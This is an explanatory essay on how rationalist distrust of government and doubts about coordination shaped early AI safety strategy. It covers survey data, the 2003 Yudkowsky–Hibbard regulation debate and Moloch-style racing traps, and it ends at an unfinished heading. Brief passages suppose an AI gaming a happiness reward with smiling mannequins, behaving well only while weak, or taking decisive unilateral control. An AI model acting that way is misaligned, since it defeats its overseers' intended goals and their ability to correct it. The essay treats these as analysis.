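# Distrust of government and doubts about coordination in the rationalist community, and their effect on AI safety strategy

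## Who were the rationalists, and what exactly did they distrust?

The rationalist community is a loose network of writers, programmers and researchers who study the errors of human reasoning, many of whom worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It grew up in the 2000s around an email list called SL4, the blog Overcoming Bias and the forum LessWrong. Many of the people and ideas behind later work on catastrophic AI risk came out of it. Many of its members doubted that governments could regulate AI well, and expected rival developers to race each other rather than agree on limits. People dispute how far those doubts explain the field's early preference for technical research over politics, partly because "distrust of government" can cover several different beliefs.

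### From a mailing list to the AI companies

The network's earliest forerunners were the extropians, technological optimists who from the early 1990s ran an email list on life extension, digital money and thinking machines. They were transhumanists, who wanted to use technology to escape the limits of the human body and mind. Many were also libertarians, who wanted a small state and wide personal freedom. In their published principles, the extropians praised "spontaneous order", a phrase associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek for order that arises with nobody in charge.

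Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, joined the list as a teenager. In 2000 he and two backers founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. At first he wanted to build a smarter-than-human machine as fast as possible. Within a few years he concluded that such a machine would probably be deadly unless its makers took great care over its goals, and the institute turned to that problem. He worked out much of the argument on SL4, which he had started at about the same time as the institute.

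Some vocabulary dates from those years. Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. SIAI's writers called a system that does so Friendly AI. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A hard takeoff is a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, driven by the system improving itself. Anyone who expects a hard takeoff has a reason to discount politics, whatever their ideology, because a parliament that needs two years to pass a law cannot respond in time to a change that takes a month.

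Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and another former extropian, started Overcoming Bias in 2006. Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily, and in 2009 he moved his essays, known as the Sequences, to the new forum LessWrong. The two men disagreed about hard takeoff, since Hanson expected slower growth spread across the whole economy. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who ran the early reader surveys, reported in *Survey Results* (2009) that 85 of the 114 readers with an opinion preferred Yudkowsky's version of the Singularity, the expected upheaval from smarter-than-human AI, to Hanson's. But AI was not every reader's chief worry. In Alexander's *2011 Survey Results*, 16.5% of 1,090 readers asked about risks to humanity picked unfriendly AI, slightly fewer than picked an engineered pandemic.

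LessWrong overlapped with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. In *2014 Survey Results*, 28.1% of 1,503 respondents called themselves effective altruists, though only 12.7% took part in that movement's community. Rationalists also had early links to AI companies. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of DeepMind, met the investor Peter Thiel through SIAI's annual conference in 2010, and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger later moved from MIRI to Anthropic. The share of survey respondents working in AI rose from 2.8% in 2014 to 18.0% in *2022 Survey Results*, but the number fell from 42 to 32 because far fewer people answered.

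### Three doubts that often get run together

Doubt about competence is the belief that governments will not understand AI well enough to regulate it usefully. A software engineer who has watched legislators struggle with much simpler technology may expect a useless AI law from them without fearing tyranny. She may also expect states to honour a good treaty if somebody else drafted it.

Doubt about coordination is the belief that rival companies or states will not keep to a joint restraint, even one that would benefit them all. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two laboratories must each choose whether to take care or rush. If both take care, each gains 3. If both rush, each gains 1. If only one rushes, it gains 5 and the careful one gains nothing. Each laboratory gains more by rushing whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both rush and each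 gains 1 instead of 3. An arms-control negotiator can respect her own government's scientists and courts and still expect the other side to cheat for this reason.

Doubt about coordination is different from distrust of government. The standard solution to a prisoner's dilemma is an authority that punishes whoever breaks the deal, so someone who had only this doubt, and was considering competing firms in one country, would have reason to want a stronger regulator. No such authority exists between states, so the doubt is stronger there.

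Fear of state power is the belief that governments able to control AI would misuse that control. A privacy campaigner, for example, may fear his country's intelligence service because he thinks it is superb at its job. This fear is in slight tension with doubt about government competence, but the two are compatible, since officials who misunderstand a technology can still seize it or use it against their opponents.

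In LessWrong's 2009 survey, 72% of 133 people said they would cooperate with another LessWrong reader in a prisoner's dilemma, but only 42% of 126 would cooperate with a robot that cared only about paperclips. Alexander asked about the robot version, the "true" prisoner's dilemma, again for *2012 Survey Results*, and 28.8% would defect, 26.7% would cooperate and 25.1% were unsure. For AI policy, the main question is then whether a competing laboratory or foreign state is more like the fellow reader or the robot.

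### How libertarian was LessWrong?

Libertarians were never a majority of survey respondents. Their share was highest in 2009, when 62 of the 138 respondents with a classifiable answer chose the label, or 45%. Including the 28 others who gave no usable answer, libertarians were 37% of all 166 respondents. Their share then fell with each survey until 2014.

| Survey | Responses | Libertarian | Liberal | Socialist or social democrat |
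|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Survey Results*, 2009 | 138 classifiable, of 166 | 45% | 38.4% | 12.3% |
| *2011 Survey Results* | 1,090 | 32.3% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
| *2012 Survey Results* | 1,195 | 30.3% | 36.0% | 27.5% |
| Census of 2013 | 1,636 | 26.7% | 35.5% | 30.7% |
| *2014 Survey Results* | 1,503 | 25.2% | 27.7% | 38.9% |
| *2022 Survey Results* | about 165 answers | 33.9% | 27.3% | about 23% |
| Census of 2023 | about 490 answers | 25.2% | 32.3% | about 29% |

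Two of the shifts in the table are probably artefacts of changes to the answer options. In 2014 Alexander renamed the "Socialist" option "Social Democratic" but kept its description, and about eight percentage points moved from liberal to the renamed option, while the libertarian share barely changed. In 2022 a new organiser mistakenly let people write in their own answers, which he suspected had split the vote. When he removed the write-in option a year later, liberals came first again and the libertarian share returned to its 2014 level.

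The drop between 2009 and 2011 is harder to explain away. One reader reanalysed the 2011 data in the comments and found that people who had been in the community longer were more likely to be libertarian and less likely to be socialist. How much of the Sequences they had read and how many points other users had awarded them made no significant difference. The drop therefore looks more like a change in who was joining than a result of reading changing people's politics. The commenter guessed that the older members had come from Overcoming Bias, "a relatively libertarian blog", and that later arrivals included more non-Americans.

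Even a quarter is a lot by ordinary standards. PRRI (2013), an American polling organisation, classed 7% of Americans as consistent libertarians and another 15% as leaning libertarian. The comparison is rough because PRRI scored people on its own scale, LessWrong asked them to pick a label, and only about 55% of LessWrong's respondents lived in the United States.

The libertarian label also meant less in practice than it might suggest. Only 26 respondents in 2014 had registered with the US Libertarian Party, against 221 Democrats, and *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports 26 registered Libertarians again, against 358 Democrats. Respondents in 2014 averaged 3.14 when asked whether taxes should be lower (1) or higher (5). In 2012, 476 people reported taking the Political Compass, an online test, and their average score was left of centre on economics and strongly anti-authoritarian.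 Suspicion of authority may therefore have extended well beyond the self-described libertarians, which is relevant to fear of state power but less so to the other two doubts.

The respondents in all of these samples chose to take part. Alexander noted in 2012 that some people who had built their lives around the community had never taken the survey, while about half of those who had were lurkers, who read the site but never wrote. A commenter in *Where does this community lean politically* added that the answer may depend on whether "the community" means everybody who reads the site or only those with a dozen well-received posts. The handful of people who set strategy at SIAI would be too few to show up in the results for either group. The published results cover taxes, immigration and the minimum wage, but not whether respondents thought a government could regulate AI.

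### Where the distrust came from

Yudkowsky called himself "a very small-'l' libertarian" and a "government-distrusting minarchist" in *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2011), an essay for Cato Unbound, the magazine of a libertarian think tank. Minarchists want to limit the state to a few functions such as police, courts and defence. He described combining those views with transhumanism and computer programming as typical of the libertarians he knew in Silicon Valley, which fits the extropian background.

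Another source was public choice theory, a branch of economics that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed from the 1960s and that later had its best-known center at George Mason University. It assumes that voters and officials respond to their own incentives just as buyers and sellers do. On this view, most voters have little reason to study policy, because a single vote almost never decides an election. An industry with a lot at stake in a rule will lobby harder than the millions of people who each lose a little from it. A regulator who approves a harmful product faces a scandal, while one who blocks a useful product seldom hears from the people it would have helped.

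On this view intelligent and well-meaning officials can still regulate badly, because nobody rewards them for doing it well. It gives doubt about competence a firmer basis than the complaint that politicians are ignorant. (It applies to AI companies too, whose managers have incentives of their own.)

Hanson and his George Mason colleagues Tyler Cowen, Alex Tabarrok and Bryan Caplan all wrote popular blogs in this vein. Their readership overlapped with LessWrong's. The average survey respondent in 2009 had read about half of Overcoming Bias. One reader, commenting on *[SEQ RERUN] Politics is the Mind-Killer*, described moving from Ayn Rand's novels to economics blogs, then to Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. In the comments to *Survey Results*, someone was puzzled that so many libertarians judged actions by their consequences. Another reader replied that most of the libertarian writing he had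 seen came from economists who argued that governments produce worse results.

We can only guess how much these blogs shaped opinion on AI. They seem to have been a minor source of recruits. In 2012, only six people named Cowen and Tabarrok's blog, Marginal Revolution, as the site that referred them, while 262 came through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. A George Mason education in incentives also did not lead to a single view of AI risk, as Hanson's dissent on hard takeoff shows.

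Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an outspoken libertarian, became one of SIAI's largest donors in the mid-2000s. His donations are well documented, but speculation about his influence goes beyond the evidence. He cannot have been the origin of the distrust, because members of SL4 were already arguing over AI regulation in 2003, and Yudkowsky had spent years among libertarian extropians before that. Donors also choose groups they already agree with. Thiel's support may have made the institute slower to reconsider its politics, but showing this would require evidence from inside the organisation.

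### The norm against political argument

Yudkowsky's *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, published on Overcoming Bias on 18 February 2007, gave the community its best-known rule about politics. He argued that people evolved in small groups where losing a political dispute could get them killed, and that they still treat such disputes as combat. Arguments become soldiers, and admitting a weakness in their own side's case feels like treason. His example was a stock puzzle from AI research, which asks whether Richard Nixon, as both a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. The puzzle is about rules with exceptions and doesn't need a politician, so using Nixon only distracts readers and perhaps puts off Republicans.

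The advice that followed was narrow. Writers making a point about science or rationality should avoid examples from current politics, use the French Revolution if they needed a political example, and resist gratuitous digs at a political party. Yudkowsky called politics an important domain to which individuals should apply their rationality, and added, "I'm not saying that I think we should be apolitical". The essay does not forbid lobbying, voting, or arguing for a law on AI.

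The slogan spread more widely than the advice. On LessWrong it became a general discouragement of political debate. Outside LessWrong, the columnist Gene Healy quoted it to support the claim that politics makes people worse, as recorded in the LessWrong post *EY “Politics is the Mind Killer” sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com*. Yudkowsky did have a low opinion of electoral politics. In *Long-dreaded politics post*, Aaronson contrasted his own strong preference between the US parties with Yudkowsky's opinion that a general election was a meaningless popularity contest between Kang and Kodos, the interchangeable space aliens who run for president in *The Simpsons*.

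Some members came to suspect that the norm kept people out of political work, and posts with titles such as *Has "politics is the mind-killer" been a mind-killer?* (2019) and *Politics is an EA blindspot* (2025) refer back to the essay. The norm did not stop readers from voting, which 58.6% of the 2014 respondents reported doing. SIAI had chosen technical work years before the essay appeared, so the norm cannot explain that choice, although it may have made people less likely to question it. Occupation seems to me at least as good an explanation for what came later. Of the 1,503 people who answered in 2014, 477 worked in practical computing, 59 worked for a government and 38 were in law.

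## What did the first AI safety writers say against regulation?

SIAI published its reasons for avoiding politics when it was about a year old. Most of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which is nearly as long as a book, is about how to design a safe machine. In section 4.2.1 (6.2.1 in a later edition), Yudkowsky discussed whether Congress should make such designs compulsory. He expected that any regulations it adopted would be "completely unworkable".

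### Why Yudkowsky trusted researchers over Congress

Yudkowsky thought the difficulty of building any AI was already a better safeguard than regulation. It meant that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the people most likely to handle Friendliness well. He thought a committee would override their judgment with whatever its own members found plausible.

In Yudkowsky's experience, the rules people found plausible resembled Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which robots cannot disobey. Everyone who had proposed a compulsory feature to him wanted it to be "unbreakable" or "nonremovable". Such proposals assume that a machine wants to dominate people and that the rule restrains it. Yudkowsky thought this assumption came from imagining the machine as a human being. He argued that if a self-improving AI ever stopped wanting to be Friendly, its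 makers had already lost. His own design let the machine rewrite itself and treat its programmers' statements as evidence that might be wrong, so that it could correct their mistakes. He predicted that legislators would mistake both features for loopholes.

Yudkowsky also doubted that inspectors could check compliance. The Foresight Institute, a think tank, had recommended in its nanotechnology guidelines that any self-replicating device encrypt its blueprint, so that a copying error would scramble it. An inspector can check for encryption but cannot easily check whether programmers have been honest with themselves about the reasons they gave a machine for its goals. Yudkowsky compared a Friendliness law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which would lead programmers who did not understand modularity to write code that only looked modular. He did not believe anyone could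 write a law that guaranteed a Friendly AI and let a court verify compliance.

A law can be worth having without guaranteeing safety. Countries keep car safety rules because they reduce deaths, even though they don't guarantee anyone's survival. Yudkowsky did consider partial benefits, and he accepted that a review board would do some good if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. But he thought the board would also cause chaos by imposing its ideas on every other project, and he judged the chaos to outweigh the benefit without estimating either.

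He also acknowledged a limit to his trust in the leading projects. More computing power lowers the intelligence people need to build an AI, but it does not make Friendliness easier. With enough computing power, "any good hacker" might build one. Safety would then depend on how many projects accepted a sound theory of Friendliness, because a project that skipped the work could finish before the others. He wrote that humanity might survive competition among ten leading projects, but not among a hundred. So the safeguard he preferred to Congress would weaken as computers improved. He concluded that Friendly AI should be built as soon as computers could support it.

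The same premises could support a limit on computing, but Yudkowsky considered such a limit impossible. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had argued in *Wired* in 2000 that "we" should relinquish certain dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not united enough to do so. At most, he argued, the United States and most other countries would ban AI while chips kept improving, and AI would come within reach of the countries that refused, then of smaller factions, and finally of a lone hacker in a basement. He wanted to see people get rid of nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, before he would believe that anyone could turn the whole planet away from computing. He thought a partial ban would give the lead to people who cared less about Friendliness.

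This is doubt about coordination, whereas his case against Congress rested mostly on doubt about competence. Instead of either policy, he recommended "selective support", which meant choosing the technology one wants and speeding it up. Supporters of a technology can do some good before they have any political power, and he gave SIAI as an example.

### Hibbard's reply and the six assumptions

The fullest early challenge came from Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, told the readers of SL4 that the institute's neglect of politics was a fundamental error. He accepted that individual researchers, many of them well-meaning, would have the breakthrough ideas, but he argued that wealthy organisations would end up with those ideas because researchers would publish them,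 sell them or develop them as employees. Governments might also seize them, as he said had happened with cryptography research in the 1970s. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers whose owners would choose the AIs' values, with companies choosing profit and governments choosing political and military power.

Hibbard thought that only a strong public movement that drove governments to regulate could make such organisations protect everyone else. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, much as existing law restrains the makers of cars and household chemicals. Although he was the one advocating regulation, he feared state power more than his opponent did. He expected governments to abuse AI and wanted voters to control them.

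Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered within a day. Few people want to destroy the world, he wrote, so the danger was that somebody would do it by accident. Anyone who knew how to give an AI whatever values they liked would also know how to give it fair ones. Anyone who lacked that knowledge would get a machine that did something other than what they had asked for. A company and an army that fought over an AI's values were therefore fighting "over who gets to commit suicide". He then attributed six assumptions to Hibbard and rejected all of them:

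1. AIs are powerful tools that serve their users' short-term goals, like any other technology.
2. An AI's power is proportional to the computing resources behind it, and everyone has much the same theory and type of AI.
3. No AI improves itself rapidly, so there is no hard takeoff and no "first" AI, and everyone's technology advances at about the same rate.
4. Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because giving a machine morals is an easy problem with reliable solutions that humans can understand.
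5. Government workers can look at a design and tell what its morality does and whether it is safe.
6. Officials can understand particular features of a design on which society and the developers have conflicting interests, and society gains more by winning that conflict than it loses by overruling people who know the machine better.

The list sets out the disagreement usefully but is not quite fair to Hibbard. In his message of 26 May 2003 to the same thread, he said he expected intelligence to rise sharply eventually, but only years or decades after the first intelligent machines. He also did not expect officials to decipher a design unaided, because designers would have to satisfy regulators that it was safe. He pointed out that governments had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

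In this exchange, Yudkowsky thought the people who might succeed in creating a Friendly AI would be able to cooperate. He claimed that creating one required a deep understanding of the prisoner's dilemma, and that anyone with that understanding could find a way to cooperate in almost any real situation. He was pessimistic about everyone else. He thought no guidelines he wrote could make a project safe unless its researchers understood enough to have written the same guidelines themselves, and he saw no chance of enforcing Friendly AI on someone who opposed it.

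Even if he was right about those researchers, his claim doesn't cover the people he feared most. In the same message he warned that "truly insane amounts of computing power" might let people build an AI by brute force without understanding it, and his argument gives no reason to expect those people to cooperate.

### A regulation in enough detail to enforce

On 26 May 2003 Yudkowsky issued a challenge that, he said, no advocate of AI regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. Hibbard responded with a draft regulation on 29 May, warning that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement.

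The rule would have covered any learning machine that could perform at least 10^15 mathematical operations per second. It would have required "human happiness" to be the machine's only initial reinforcement value. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different behaviours and comes to favour those that earn a higher score. The score would have come from a separate program, trained by experts in human behaviour to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

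Hibbard chose the threshold, which he called a guess, to cover machines well above human intelligence but not applications such as weather forecasting. A harmless learning system that needed more computing power could be exempted on application. The threshold was high for its time: in 2001 Yudkowsky had estimated that a single chip performed about a billion operations per second, so reaching the threshold would have taken about a million such chips.

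Hibbard sketched a strict and a looser way to enforce the rule. Under the strict version, only a government project could develop learning machines above the threshold. He modelled it on the Manhattan Project, with private contractors and perhaps several competing designs. He expected its huge budget to attract talented designers who might otherwise join an outlaw project. The national academies of science and engineering would oversee the inspection of every design.

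Hibbard wanted to start with the hardware to find illegal projects. Only a few factories made the world's chips, and the industry was already discussing a scheme, which he opposed, to put copyright protection into every chip. A similar mechanism could go into every chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the threshold, which is 10^12 or 10^11 operations per second. The chip would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on one closely connected problem, and it would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Governments could also ban open sales of chips above that level and reserve them for inspected server centres. Police would recruit informers, since a project of this size needs many people and some of them quarrel or take bribes.

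Internationally, treaties would ban the military use of learning machines above the threshold. They would also create bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to coordinate regulation and inspection between countries.

The looser version added licences for private projects. Inspectors would work inside the design teams, and the designers would have to convince them that the design complied.

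Hibbard named several ways the plan could fail. Somebody might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second, one ten-thousandth of the threshold. A new technology such as quantum computing might let anyone with $100 million reach 10^30 operations per second. Or Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire some brilliant designers. Three days earlier, Hibbard had admitted that a country that refused to regulate was "a disturbing problem". He had offered little against it except the hope that democracies would spread and learn to work together.

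Still, the draft is specific enough to argue with, as the challenge required. Yudkowsky attacked it over the happiness clause, which requires somebody to have understood a machine's morals. The computing limits, chip controls and inspections do not require officials to have that understanding.

### What a machine might do to make people happy

Yudkowsky objected that a drug could satisfy the happiness rule, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with the right expressions. As long as the machine was too weak to replace people with mannequins, it would seem to work, and inspectors would see a machine that made people happy.

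Hibbard answered on 30 May 2003 that this described a crude reflex, not an intelligent mind. He argued that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world and learn from it that human happiness goes with family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value for him, and that it had never tempted him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

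Yudkowsky's argument was stronger. Hibbard gave good reasons to think that the machine could distinguish a woman from a doll, but none to think that its score would depend on the difference. If the program that recognises happiness gives a doll's smile the highest score, a more accurate model of the world only helps the machine find that dolls are an easier way to get that score. Hibbard later proposed a different design, in which people's expressions of agreement would help train the program to recognise happiness.

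But he fairly objected in return that SIAI's own guidelines relied on words such as "good" and "valid" without defining them, so any organisation could interpret them to suit itself. Yudkowsky had already conceded on 10 May that his theory was incomplete, and neither man had a goal that a legislator could safely have written into law.

Yudkowsky drew a political conclusion from Hibbard's mistake. He wrote that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows", and that Hibbard had just demonstrated the sort of fatal error that would follow. He added that he was not given to passing regulations, but that if he were, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture. This may have been only a jibe, but it comes close to meeting his own challenge, since it names a specific thing to forbid and, in his view, would have made the world safer. Hibbard replied that a ban on reinforcement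 learning would ensure safety "by eliminating intelligence".

The passages that Hibbard quoted from this reply do not mention the threshold, the chip controls or the treaties, all of which could operate without the happiness clause. Without that clause, however, inspectors could stop projects but would have no test for certifying one as safe. That is closer to how MIRI would use computing limits in the draft treaty it wrote two decades later.

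After the debate, Hibbard accused SIAI of contempt for the democratic process. The exchange reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He kept up the argument for years. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) doubted that the institute could beat Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense to true AI. If it did, he expected the government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977 and, by Hibbard's account, was treated this way.

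In May 2006, Hibbard (2006) asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether SIAI intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments had time to react. If not, he asked how anyone would enforce SIAI's design without governments.

### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

The closest thing to an answer is *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter that Yudkowsky had in draft by that August. It sorts plans for reducing a danger by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs enough talent, will and money in one place to accomplish a specific task. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the countries of the United Nations, to act in a certain way. A unanimous strategy needs everyone to cooperate, because a single person or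 small group that refuses can make it fail catastrophically.

He thought that strategies requiring everyone's cooperation were unworkable, and that those requiring a majority sometimes succeed but take decades, enormous effort and some luck. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he observed, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

The right strategy depends on how hard each one is to carry out, how much damage one AI can do, and how well other AIs can defend against it. Yudkowsky treated these last two as facts of nature that nobody can choose, and he described four possibilities.

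| What AI turns out to be like | Strategy that fits |
|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unFriendly ones | Majoritarian |
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself, and one Friendly AI with the help of human institutions can hold off any number of unFriendly ones | Local and fairly easy |
| The first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unFriendly, or protect humanity from later AIs if it is Friendly | Local but extremely difficult |
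| One AI can destroy humanity even when Friendly AIs defend it, and no AI can stop people from building more | Unanimous, and therefore hopeless |

Yudkowsky suggested that legislation could help in the majoritarian case, by requiring researchers to report publicly how they keep their AIs Friendly or by penalising those whose AIs cause damage. Some mistakes would get through, but the well-behaved majority of AIs could contain them. His argument against regulation therefore applied only if one bad AI could do unlimited harm.

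Yudkowsky thought it probably could, because of what he called the first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on the character of whichever mind first crosses some threshold of ability. The threshold might be the point at which an AI's improvements to itself start to lead to further improvements. To show how fast things might then move, he imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a human. It works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made molecules from commercial laboratories, and uses them to begin building atomic-scale machinery. This might take a week, during which the AI would have more than 19,000 years of thinking time. Yudkowsky admitted that he had invented the details. As a precedent, he cited humans, who got only slightly ahead of chimpanzees but developed all the technology.

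In such a world a rival a few days behind might never catch up, and a law that punished the makers of a harmful AI would be useless because nobody would be alive to enforce it. The same speed also makes the task smaller in one respect, because a single group has to get Friendly AI right only once, in one place, and the machine can then protect everyone from whatever others build. Later writers called such a decisive step a pivotal act. But the group must succeed at the first attempt, before anyone with lower standards finishes.

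That partly answers Hibbard. Nobody would have to enforce the design on rivals by law, because the first Friendly AI would remove the danger they posed. But this argument would do little to reassure someone who thought voters should have a say. Judging by the 2003 exchange, Yudkowsky would reply that a properly built AI represents the whole species and leaves its makers with no special power. The public would have to take the makers' word for that, since he also thought outsiders could not check.

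He applied the same classification to the pace of technology. He considered speeding up a desirable technology a local strategy and slowing down a dangerous one a difficult majoritarian strategy. Halting or relinquishing a technology, he argued, tends to require "an impossible unanimous strategy". This generalized his 2001 answer to Joy.

### What depends on a hard takeoff

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in the 2003 thread, thought much of the quarrel was about the speed of takeoff. In the passage that Hibbard quoted on 26 May, Goertzel distinguished people who thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely from those who expected a soft one, in which true AI arrives gradually. He thought a soft takeoff would leave room for government regulation and careful peer review, and that Hibbard was exploring those possibilities. He thought much of SIAI's case applied better to a hard takeoff.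 Goertzel himself expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring.

Yudkowsky partly agreed. He had written on 10 May that he was not worried about AIs that could not improve themselves rapidly, and that he might dismiss disputes over them as "ordinary politics". Without a hard takeoff, there may be no first mover whose character determines the outcome, and governments have time to notice an accident and respond. The case for putting everything into one excellent project is then much weaker.

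Officials judging a design from outside may be unable to tell a safe goal from a fatal one even if they have ten years instead of a week. A slow takeoff would give them failures to learn from, but those failures might mislead them if a machine behaves well only while it is weak. The incentives that make legislators prefer a popular rule to a sound one also do not depend on how fast AI develops.

Whether relinquishment requires everyone to take part depends more on the price of building a dangerous AI than on how fast the AI improves afterwards. If a lone hacker can build one, everyone in the world has to refrain. If it takes a five-billion-dollar computer and chips from a handful of factories, it could be enough for a short list of companies and governments to refrain, and a majority of powerful states might be able to police them. Yudkowsky's 2001 argument assumed that the price would keep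 falling, while Hibbard's chip controls were meant to keep it high.

A hard takeoff even strengthens the case for some kinds of government action. If the first mistake is fatal, penalties afterward are useless, but preventing anyone from making that mistake becomes more valuable. Yudkowsky objected to prevention because he thought it could not work, so his own reasoning would give anyone who came to think it could work a reason to want it.

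In the chapter, Yudkowsky defended planning for a hard takeoff even under uncertainty. He argued that an AI designed to stay Friendly through a sudden jump in intelligence should also stay Friendly if it grows slowly, whereas one designed for slow growth may fail in a jump. If no jump came, he wrote, it should be possible to switch to making a majority of AIs Friendly. This is sensible engineering, but as a political plan it conflicts with his own warning that majoritarian strategies take decades, because a community that waited for proof of a slow takeoff before building a political movement would start very late.

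## Why did they expect competitors to race rather than agree?

Yudkowsky's early case against relinquishing AI depended on how many people would have to refrain from building it. In the 2010s he and other rationalists worked out more general explanations of why people who would all gain from an agreement often fail to reach or keep one.

### Moloch and the polluted lake

Alexander gave the best-known explanation in *Meditations on Moloch*, a 30 July 2014 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. Moloch is a god in the Bible whose worshippers sacrificed children, and the poet Allen Ginsberg used the name for the cruelty of modern civilisation. Alexander used it for competition that makes everyone worse off and that no competitor can stop alone. The name was still in use in 2025, when *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traced the title of a new AI paper back to his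 essay.

Alexander's example is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each owned by a different company. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month without pollution, but every farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm in the lake by $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every owner runs one, each farm earns $700. But an owner who switches his off saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste, so he earns $999 while everyone else earns $699. The other owners have the same incentive, and if they all switch off their filters, every farm earns nothing again.

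Alexander listed 14 situations of this kind, from sweatshops to arms races, and called them multipolar traps. In the harshest ones, some competitors can get ahead by giving up something they value, and the others must do the same or lose. Afterwards everyone is in about the same competitive position as before, but without the thing they gave up. An AI company that shortens its safety tests to release a product first is like the owner who switches off his filter.

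Alexander thought governments could solve some of these problems. He described the lake example as the core of his objection to libertarianism, because a government can require filters and punish anyone who doesn't use one. Countries have no government above them, so they keep buying missiles they would all prefer not to need. He also thought that politicians fall into traps of their own because they compete for votes and donations. An absolute ruler would escape that competition but might turn out to be another Stalin.

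He named three other things that stop competition from destroying everything people value: spare resources, physical limits, and the need to please customers and voters. He expected technology to weaken all of them. For instance, employers have to let workers sleep, but they could replace those workers with robots that don't need to. He ended by hoping that a superintelligence with human values could coordinate everyone, which would make building one safely the way out of the trap.

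Alexander's critics thought he had made the traps look too hard to escape. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argued that he had assumed people are completely selfish, and that his conclusion changes if they are only 95% selfish. In the lake example, an owner who counted every dollar his neighbours lost as five cents of his own would pay about $51 a month to stop his pollution, which is enough for a cheap filter but not for a $300 one. A reader of the essay objected that scientists can raise standards without all moving at once, by giving more credit to colleagues whose methods are a little stricter than usual. A list of traps also cannot show how often people avoid them.

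### Three reasons why bad outcomes last

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about when a person can expect to do better than established experts and institutions, Yudkowsky sorted the causes of lasting failure into three groups. His main example was the formula that American hospitals fed through a vein to babies who could not digest food. Its fat came from soybean oil, and many of these babies suffered liver and brain damage. Yudkowsky cited a trial of babies whose livers were already damaged, in which 18 of the 49 on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, against 4 of the 42 on fish oil. By his account, only one hospital in the United States could provide a correctly made formula in 2012.

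One cause is that the people who make a decision may gain nothing from making it well. A large study might have convinced doctors that the soybean formula was dangerous. But journals and university hiring committees reward researchers for discovering an effect, not for confirming it, so a researcher who ran the study would have received little credit for a lot of expensive work.

Another is asymmetric information, where one person knows something but cannot credibly tell the people who need to know it. The standard example is a used car. A sound car is worth $10,000, but the buyer cannot tell whether it has a hidden fault and offers only $8,000. Some owners of sound cars refuse to sell at that price, which makes the remaining cars worse on average and buyers warier. Yudkowsky thought public warnings have the same problem. Someone who knows that babies are dying sounds much like the many other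 people demanding attention for a cause.

The third cause, which Yudkowsky considered the most important, is a bad Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Buyers and sellers each use the website Craigslist because the other group is there. Yudkowsky imagined a better site, Danslist. Everyone would gain if they all moved to it together, but the first person to move would find it empty, so everyone stays on Craigslist.

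AI developers could run into all three problems. A company that builds a dangerous system keeps the profits while everyone shares the danger, and a careful laboratory may be unable to prove to its rivals that it is careful. The third problem is less hopeless than Alexander's lake, where a fish farmer always gains by switching off his filter, so somebody has to police the lake forever. If everyone moved to Danslist, nobody would want to go back. The book's visitor from a better-run world describes promises that take effect only when enough other people have made them, and is surprised that people on Earth use the idea mainly to fund video games.

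Yudkowsky's examples also show that bad equilibria can end. He used to illustrate the problem with infections from tubes placed in large veins, which killed 60,000 American patients a year, although a five-item checklist could prevent half or more of them. When he looked again in 2015, hospitals had begun to adopt such precautions and the infections had fallen by 43%, so he chose another example. But the improvement took many years, so it offers little reassurance to people who expect a hard takeoff, in which AI would advance much faster.

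### A model of racing developers

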